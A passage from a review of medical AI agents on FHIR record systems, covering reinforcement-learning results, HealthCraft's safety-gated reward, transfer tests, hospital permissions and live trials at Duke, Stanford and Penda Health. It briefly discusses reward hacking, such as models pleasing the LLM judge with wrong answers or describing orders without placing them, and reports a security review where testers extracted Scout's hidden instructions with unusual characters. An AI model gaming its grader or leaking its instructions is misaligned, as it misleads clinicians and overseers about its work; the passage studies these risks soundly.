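Knorr and colleagues gave the model a retriever and a Python tool, like those of the best original agent. Their retriever can also follow the references from a patient's medication orders to the drugs, which the original agents often failed to do. The model still has to request both types of resource and match them. It gets the reward only if its answer is in the required format and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepts it.

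They tested the model on 424 questions kept out of training. The training set probably had about 2,100 questions, the number *MedUIGym* lists for the same benchmark. They tried three versions of the training:

| Qwen3-8B | Correct in a single attempt | Correct at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Basic GRPO | 64% | Not reported |
| GRPO with a looser limit on updates | 62% | Not reported |
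| The same, without groups that all succeed or all fail | 76.7% | 79.7% |

Dropping the uninformative groups added about 15 points. The final score is well above 47.2%, the share of questions that the untrained model answered correctly at least once in five attempts, so the training did more than make the model repeat its occasional successes.

The model first learned to answer that no record exists, which is correct for 110 of the 424 questions (26%). The final model can't have relied on this answer alone, because even if it got all 110 of those questions right, it must have answered at least 68% of the others correctly.

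Most of what the model learned seems to be how this record system works. The questions require finding the right type of resource, matching a label, and then sorting or counting. They need little medical judgement, and the reward doesn't measure any. Knorr and colleagues conclude that the small model had lacked specialisation, not capacity. They didn't test it on another hospital's server, and the training and test questions come from the same set of 100 patients and 80 templates. The gain is good evidence that a hospital could teach a small model its own record system and run the model on its own computers, but weak evidence that training improved the model's medical judgement.

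The same judge supplied the training reward and the test score, so the model could have learned to give answers the judge would accept, even if they were wrong. A physician's check makes this unlikely for the basic GRPO run, where 96.7% of the answers the judge accepted were correct. The physician didn't check the run that scored 76.7%.

### HealthCraft: an emergency department with safety rules

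*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) presents an emergency medicine environment designed for reinforcement learning. The environment's database holds 3,987 generated FHIR records, including records for patients, beds, staff and insurance. Agents access them through 24 tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which CHI-Bench also uses. Twelve tools look things up, four do calculations, six change records, and two carry out a whole discharge or transfer.

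The environment includes some deliberate irregularities. Searches stop at ten results without any sign that there are more, some lab results arrive two hours late, and some abnormal findings have nothing to do with the patient's complaint. But patients don't get better or worse between the agent's actions, which Dent considers the environment's largest departure from reality.

The 195 tasks range from a simple lookup to a mass-casualty event that takes 15 or more coordinated tool calls. They cover clinical reasoning, finding information, multi-step workflows, communication, safety decisions and timing. The grader applies 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of which are safety-critical.

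One such criterion concerns a patient with chest pain, who might be having a heart attack or an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors often treat heart attacks with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting, but in a patient with a dissection these drugs can make the bleeding fatal. The agent must not order one while a dissection is still possible, and a script can check this in the log of tool calls.

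The reward for an attempt is:

- r = 0 if it fails any safety-critical criterion
- r = (criteria met) / (all criteria) otherwise

Suppose the chest-pain task has 11 criteria. One attempt does everything else right but orders the anticoagulant. Another avoids the anticoagulant but leaves three items out of the notes:

| Attempt | Criteria met | Plain average | Dent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the anticoagulant | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0 |
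| Leaves out three items | 8 of 11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the reward were the plain average of the criteria scores, training would push the model towards the attempt that could kill the patient. Dent reports that models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria on a task and scored zero because the one they missed was safety-critical.

Dent tested two models from spring 2026, with three attempts at each task:

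| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met, single attempt | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Every criterion met, all three attempts | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with a safety failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Every criterion met, multi-step workflows | 1.0% | 0% |

Attempts with a safety failure score zero, so Claude Opus 4.6's other attempts must have met about 87% of their criteria on average, though most still missed at least one.

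The safety rule could make training difficult. In many of the multi-step workflows, the agents met about half of the criteria but nearly always failed a safety-critical one, so their reward was zero. If all eight attempts in a group score zero, they provide no training signal for GRPO. Training would then help the model least with the tasks it performs most dangerously. A smaller penalty would provide a signal, but it might also let the model earn reward for good documentation despite placing a dangerous order. Dent plans to compare the two approaches.

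### Why the reward isn't ready for training

Dent released HealthCraft only as a test and reports no training runs. The main concern is that a model could learn to exploit the reward. Dent added ten tasks in which the agent should hold back, such as by not ordering a head scan for a child with a minor injury. In 60 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 met 96.2% of the criteria that forbid an action. As in MedAgentBench, a model can meet these criteria by doing nothing, so rewarding it for meeting them teaches it little about when to hold back.

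These tasks are still useful for testing. In four of six attempts at one task, the agent started insulin for a patient whose acidosis came from alcohol and starvation, not diabetes. The patient's blood sugar was normal, and insulin could have lowered it dangerously.

An LLM judge grades 63.5% of the original criteria. Dent rewrote 44 of these criteria as automatic checks of the tool log and compared the checks with the judge on 264 verdicts. They disagreed on 63. In 46 of those, the judge accepted an action even though the log showed no successful tool call for it. A model trained with this judge might learn to describe orders instead of placing them, a mistake that agents in PhysicianBench already make.

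Software faults could do similar damage. After Dent fixed six, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. Researchers can correct and rerun a faulty test, but a model trained in a faulty environment may have learned to work around the faults.

### What to hold back from training

Once a model has trained in an environment, its score there depends on how much the test resembles the training:

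| Held back from training | What a good score can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The agent can answer similar questions about the same group of patients | Knorr and colleagues |
| Patients | It hasn't just memorised the charts | *EHR-RobustGym*, in its single-patient tasks |
| Kinds of task | It can do work it hasn't practised | Wang and colleagues |
| Hospitals | It can cope with other codes and habits | Wang and colleagues, on a second database |

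Held-out data is a fair test only if it also stays out of later training. Anyone can train on a public answer key, so PatientFlowSynth keeps some of its patients private. HealthCraft's tasks and criteria are all public, and Dent plans a separate set of about 1,000 tasks for training. But held-out patients from the same hospital as the public ones have the same local codes, so they can't show whether an agent would work at other hospitals.

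### How much carries over

Wang and colleagues measured transfer between tasks on the extended MedAgentBench. They trained models on 26 types of task and held back six. These are the results of plain GRPO, without the written procedures that their full system adds:

| Model | Practised types, before and after | New types, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.8% → 68.5% | 20.0% → 38.3% |
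| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.8% → 55.4% | 6.7% → 38.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.8% → 72.3% | 31.7% → 26.7% |

The six new types have only 60 test tasks, so the smaller Qwen model's decline amounts to three tasks and could be chance. A larger test with 15 more types and 450 tasks gives a better estimate for Qwen3.5-9B, which improved from 38.4% to 51.6%, about half its gain on the practised types. All these tasks used the same patients' records, so they don't measure transfer to another hospital.

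For that, Wang and colleagues trained their full system to query MIMIC-III with SQL instead of FHIR. They then tested it on eICU, a database from 160 US hospitals with a different structure. The untrained model found the two sets of questions about equally hard:

| Database | Before training | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (used for training) | 25.3% | 89.0% |
| eICU (other hospitals) | 26.2% | 37.2% |

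The gain was 64 points on the familiar database and 11 on eICU, the new one. The system had help in reaching even the 11-point gain, because it could write new procedures from its failures on eICU before its final attempts. No comparable test exists for FHIR, where a shared format might make the drop smaller, although local codes would still be a problem.

Training on several datasets at once doesn't guarantee broad improvement either. *MedUIGym* trained screen-based agents on eight sources, including FHIR-AgentBench, and tested them on nine others. The larger model's average on those nine rose from 13.1 to 22.2 after GRPO, but two sets of prediction tasks account for about 70% of that gain. On the original MedAgentBench, the larger model improved from 9.0% to 13.7%, while the smaller one fell from 16.3% to 7.7%. Neither model completed any PhysicianBench task before or after training.

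The mix of training examples also matters. After training only on successful answers to the answerable questions in the SQL-based *EHR-RobustGym*, Qwen3-8B handled 1.1% of the unanswerable ones correctly. With the same number of examples split between answerable and unanswerable questions, it succeeded on about 30% of each.

Some of the gains from training Qwen3-14B, a larger model, carried over to other record databases. Its score rose from 35.4% to 51.2% on one outside test, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on a harder one. Training can also damage skills that a medical test wouldn't measure. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 78.9% to 33.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. A hospital that trained such a model on its own records would need to test whether it could still do arithmetic, such as dose calculations.

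## From the test server to a working hospital

Jiang and colleagues wrote that MedAgentBench could easily move into live record systems because it uses the same standard interface. This is plausible for the requests, since a search for a potassium result looks much the same on a test server as on a hospital's. But a hospital also controls who may send that search, which records it returns, and what happens to an order from outside software.

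### Logging in and asking for permission

A HAPI FHIR server with its default settings answers anyone who can reach it. Hospitals usually control outside programs through SMART on FHIR, an HL7 standard for logging in and granting permissions. The hospital registers the program in advance. When a clinician opens it, the program asks for a list of permissions, called scopes. For MedAgentBench's potassium task, the list might be:

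```
launch user/Observation.rs user/MedicationRequest.c user/ServiceRequest.c
```

The first word requests the context, such as which patient's chart is open. "User" limits the program to what this clinician may do, and the letters after each resource type stand for reading (r), searching (s) and creating (c). After the clinician logs in, the record system issues a token, which the program attaches to every request. The system can grant fewer permissions than the program requests. The token also expires, often within an hour, so a program that doesn't renew it may lose access during a long task.

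These controls can make an agent safer than it looks in a test. If the scopes begin with "patient" instead of "user", the token covers only one patient's chart, and the agent can't place an order for anyone else, even if it reasons badly. MedAgentBench's server, by contrast, gives the agent access to all 100 charts.

An empty search result can also mean that the records exist but permissions hide them. A hospital might let a program read lab results but not vital signs, and a server can leave out records that the clinician isn't allowed to see. In PatientFlowSynth, agents already had trouble telling missing evidence from a failed search.

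From January to April 2026, Duke University's health system conducted a formal security review of Scout, an LLM-based program that answers questions about one patient's chart by searching it in several steps, and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers tried and failed to make Scout leak one patient's data into another's. But the standalone version relied on the main record system to control who could see which patient, and didn't enforce this itself. Testers could also extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than intended by substituting unusual characters. The developers resolved these findings before the wider rollout. Scout doesn't recommend or order treatment, so an agent that writes to the chart would probably need a longer review.

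### What else differs from a plain server

| | Plain test server | Hospital's interface | Possible effect on the potassium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stores any valid resource | May accept only some types, or none | The agent finds the low result but can't order anything |
| Signature | An "active" order counts at once | An order may wait as a draft until a clinician signs | A grader that looks for an active order fails the agent |
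| Extra fields | Few or none | Vendors add their own | The agent overlooks a field that matters |
| Alerts | None | Warnings about duplicates, doses and interactions | The agent has to respond or ask someone |
| Traffic | One test at a time | Staff and other software share the system | Requests are slow, or the server refuses them |
| Log | Tool calls, kept for grading | A lasting record of who did what | The hospital must be able to trace the order |

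The limit on writing matters most for agents that place orders. OpenAI's connection to Epic, the record software that Duke and many other American hospitals use, is read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Through that connection, an agent could do the half of MedAgentBench that only requires reading records, but it couldn't place orders.

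Some extra fields, which HL7 calls "modifier extensions", change the meaning of the resource that contains them. HL7 requires programs to check for these fields. Such a field could turn a prescription into an instruction not to take the drug. An agent that has worked only with plain test records has had no practice handling them.

Some of the chart may not be available through FHIR. Stanford's hospitals run ChatEHR, an assistant that loads a patient's record into a language model. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that most of its data arrive in FHIR format, but referral records and information about organ transplants don't. Speed was another problem. ChatEHR answered most queries in under 20 seconds, but for patients with complex records, collecting the record as a FHIR bundle took over 95% of the waiting time, so a faster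 model would hardly have helped.

Audit logs also need to change. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, written for the record vendors' trade association, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) point out that certified software already logs who accessed which record and when. They want an agent's log to preserve the whole sequence of steps, because an agent works too fast for anyone to watch. Test environments are ahead of hospitals in this respect, since grading often requires that sequence.

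The requests that work on a test server also work in a hospital, but the agent has not dealt with the hospital's permissions, missing data, delays and signatures before. "Easily" seems too optimistic for an agent that places orders, and fairly optimistic even for one that only reads records.

### Live use at Duke and Stanford

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run before the wider rollout, in which 20 participants completed 200 structured cases, either with Scout or with the ordinary record system alone. Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, and experts who didn't know which method had been used judged the work done with Scout no less accurate. The trial tested Scout together with a clinician, who could correct a poor answer before handing in the work, so Scout alone might have scored worse.

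Over 11 months of the rollout, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks. Yeh and colleagues measured this use but didn't assess Scout's accuracy again. Tasks cost far more than in short tests. Total fees divided by the number of tasks with a recorded cost come to about $1.70 per task, at least 25 times the few cents that Chen, Postelnik and colleagues paid on MedAgentBench. Searches of a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with 13 cents for the last 30 days. Duke replaced the unlimited option with a two-year window, which saves money but can leave out an old diagnosis. Cheaper models also lowered costs, and by September 2026 the average task cost 25 cents.

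At Stanford, Shah and colleagues looked for unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries, first in a pilot and then after the general release. They separated hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, from inaccuracies, which contradict it:

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After release, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
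| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The pilot predicted the later error rate well. Both columns come from clinicians using the same system on real charts, so they show that a live pilot can predict the error rate in wider live use, but not that a test server can.

Results on one task were also a poor guide to results on another. In earlier Stanford pilots, two thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026), Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues had agents at Stanford judge whether blood cultures were appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity, and their judgments changed with the wording of the prompt.

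Other hospital studies measure usage and workload, which are even further from task success. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, gave 28 physicians at a European hospital an assistant inside Epic for a month and found that 64% used it daily. A randomised trial listed as UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* uses physicians' own ratings of their task load as its main outcome. A tool could do well on both measures even if it left out a patient's allergy.

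### Running silently beside clinicians

A hospital can also run an agent on current patients and hide its output from staff. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends this "silent mode" for LLM judges before clinical use, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar "shadow deployment" for other high-risk features.

The agent then has to work with whatever information the clinicians have at that moment. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a prospective study of tumor board meetings, notes that simulated and retrospective cases often contain more complete information than doctors have at a live meeting, where referrals can be incomplete and time is short. MIRA's designers removed such incomplete cases.

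In silent mode, the agent's orders never reach the chart, as in MedAgentBench, and a scan that the doctor didn't order has no result, as in MIRA and ClinEnv. Once the agent and the doctor disagree, the agent has to continue from the doctor's decision instead of its own. Silent mode therefore works best for testing a single decision, such as one reply to an e-consult, and becomes less informative with each further step. None of the order-placing FHIR agents in the earlier sections seems to have been tested in a published silent-mode trial.

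### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. AI Consult isn't a FHIR agent, and the clinician makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits by clinicians with and without access to AI Consult. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in silent mode, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

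Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back or an unplanned transfer to emergency care.

| Measure | Study | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, rated by physicians | Korom and colleagues | – | 16% fewer |
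| Treatment errors, rated by physicians | Korom and colleagues | – | 13% fewer |
| Diagnostic errors, rated by GPT-4.1 | Korom and colleagues | – | 19% fewer |
| Treatment errors, rated by GPT-4.1 | Korom and colleagues | – | 22% fewer |
| Patients who said they weren't feeling better | Korom and colleagues | 4.3% | 3.8% (not significant) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.0% | 2.2% (not significant) |

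The tool's benefit was largest when a language model rated the notes, smaller when physicians rated them, and too small to detect in the patients. This may be because the physicians could only rate what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes. Agweyu and colleagues also found clearly better documentation in the group with the tool.

The tool may still have helped. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most patients recover from a cough or a fever whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for any tool to improve the outcome.

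Both studies revealed problems that a test of the model alone would miss. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its responses slowed so much that they often came too late. Penda's engineers had not seen this in testing and had to rewrite the software. Clinicians also ignored many red alerts at first, so Penda had to coach them. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases.

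### 4,363 ratings from OpenAI

OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses when it was connected to health records. Across 4,363 ratings and 27 uses, such as reviewing medications or preparing for a visit, the physicians judged 99.1% of the responses safe, Fierce Healthcare reports. If that percentage refers to ratings, about 39 were unfavourable.

A safe response can still be incomplete or useless, so the figure isn't a success rate. The responses were also text for a clinician to read, not orders that could be checked on a server. The company ran the evaluation itself, and the published summary doesn't make clear whether the records belonged to current patients or whether anyone acted on the responses. The figure is still reasonable evidence that obviously dangerous answers are rare.

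### Does a test score predict live performance?

None of these live studies reports how the same agent performed on a FHIR test server, and there seems to be no published comparison of test-server and clinical performance. It is therefore unknown whether an agent that scores 60% on PhysicianBench would do better in a clinic than one that scores 45%, though the scores probably have some predictive value.

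The wider evidence is also limited. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) grades the evidence for 29 medical agents from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients). Its table lists 20 agents at E0 and nine at E1, which covers simulations and early observation. None has reached E2, a prospective study of the agent's effect on clinical work. In a November review, Ardic (2026) likewise found "relatively limited prospective evaluation in routine clinical practice".

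Stanford is well placed to make the comparison because PhysicianBench came from its own e-consults. Researchers could run several models on the benchmark and then, in silent mode, on new e-consults as they arrive. Specialists could grade the agents' replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the models ranked in the same order in both tests, hospitals would have some reason to trust the benchmark.

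User feedback is a poor substitute for such grading. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant inside an academic hospital's record system. Clinicians could give each answer a thumbs up or down, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Nurses responded more often than residents, so the ratings don't represent all users equally.

Feedback is especially unlikely to catch omissions, because a clinician who hasn't read the whole chart can't see what an answer left out. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, found that omissions were the main problem when models answered questions using Stanford patients' notes. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the chart, but even the best set-up left out about a fifth of the facts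 in the reference answers. A test with an answer key can detect such omissions, which is a good reason to keep testing after an agent goes live.

### What should a test measure?

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argued in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) for scoring all the steps an agent takes to reach a decision. They want benchmarks to measure whether each action is sensible at that point, and whether the agent avoids unnecessary tests and costs as well as unsafe steps, such as prescribing without checking for contraindications. A script that only checks whether the agent placed the correct order would pass an agent that also ordered five unnecessary scans.

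Tests would count a range of good practice as correct, defined by expert panels, guidelines and observed care. This would be fairer than ClinEnv's comparison with one hospital team, but the range may be hard to agree on, as it was for the potassium cases in *Don't stop the heart*. The goals of diagnosing correctly and limiting blood tests also conflict. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians and made more correct diagnoses, so a combined score would have to set how many extra blood tests one more correct diagnosis is worth. Separate scores would leave that judgement to the hospital.

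*Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* takes a similar position but puts more weight on the reasoning an agent shows the clinician. Competent doctors can reach different decisions, so the paper proposes grading whether the reasoning is safe and based on evidence, alongside the decision and the patient's outcome. Graders would need to be careful, since PhysicianBench's agents often wrote a sound plan and then failed to place the order.

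Unell and colleagues propose measuring whether users accept an answer. Their program predicted rejections better when it was given the user's profession and department as well as the question. This suggests that the same answer can suit one clinician and not another, which a fixed answer key can't capture. But a user's acceptance doesn't show that an answer is correct. In the Kenyan trial, experts considered the clinicians' responses to red alerts justified in only 28.4% of cases.

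Shah and colleagues doubt that any set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people will ask of an open-ended assistant. Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks in ChatEHR matched a task in MedHELM, the broad medical benchmark that had guided their choice of models. For fixed jobs, such as screening patients for hospice care, they keep a set of real cases with agreed answers and rerun it whenever a model changes. They also periodically re-extract some of the same records to detect changes in the data. This seems the most practical approach for a hospital because it tests the model with the hospital's own codes and interface, on the task the hospital needs done.

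### The price of a live evaluation

On a test server, researchers can test 12 models on the same 100 patients, then reset the server and start again. Once physicians had reviewed PhysicianBench's tasks, anyone could reuse them. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost only 4 cents per patient, but the trial needed 103 clinicians and the consent of thousands of patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after each visit, and six family physicians judged the reported events.

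Rare outcomes are the main reason for the size. To detect a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall from 2% to 1%. They also allowed for patients of the same clinician having similar outcomes (a factor of 1.5) and for losing 10% of patients. With those allowances, the formula gives about 7,700 patients in total, not far from their target of 9,000. But their best estimate of the real effect was only 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients, and a hospital comparing two good agents would probably be looking for an even smaller difference.

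Results from live trials also go out of date quickly. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe the tool at one point in time.

The risk to patients depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In the trial, experts judged 4.2% of the reviewed red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but a clinician decided whether to act on it. There were 33 serious adverse events across both groups, and the reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If an agent could sign its own orders, no clinician would check them first, and at the same rate of bad advice, about one order in 24 would be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

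Hospitals can limit that risk by setting criteria for stopping in advance, starting in silent mode, and then letting the agent prepare drafts for a few clinicians. Kameron Black, who helped build MedAgentBench, said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that hospitals need to know how often agents make errors, and what kind, before using them. Hospitals can get a first estimate of both from a test server, without involving patients, and then correct it for their own charts in silent mode. They can measure how often clinicians miss bad drafts only once clinicians are using the agent.
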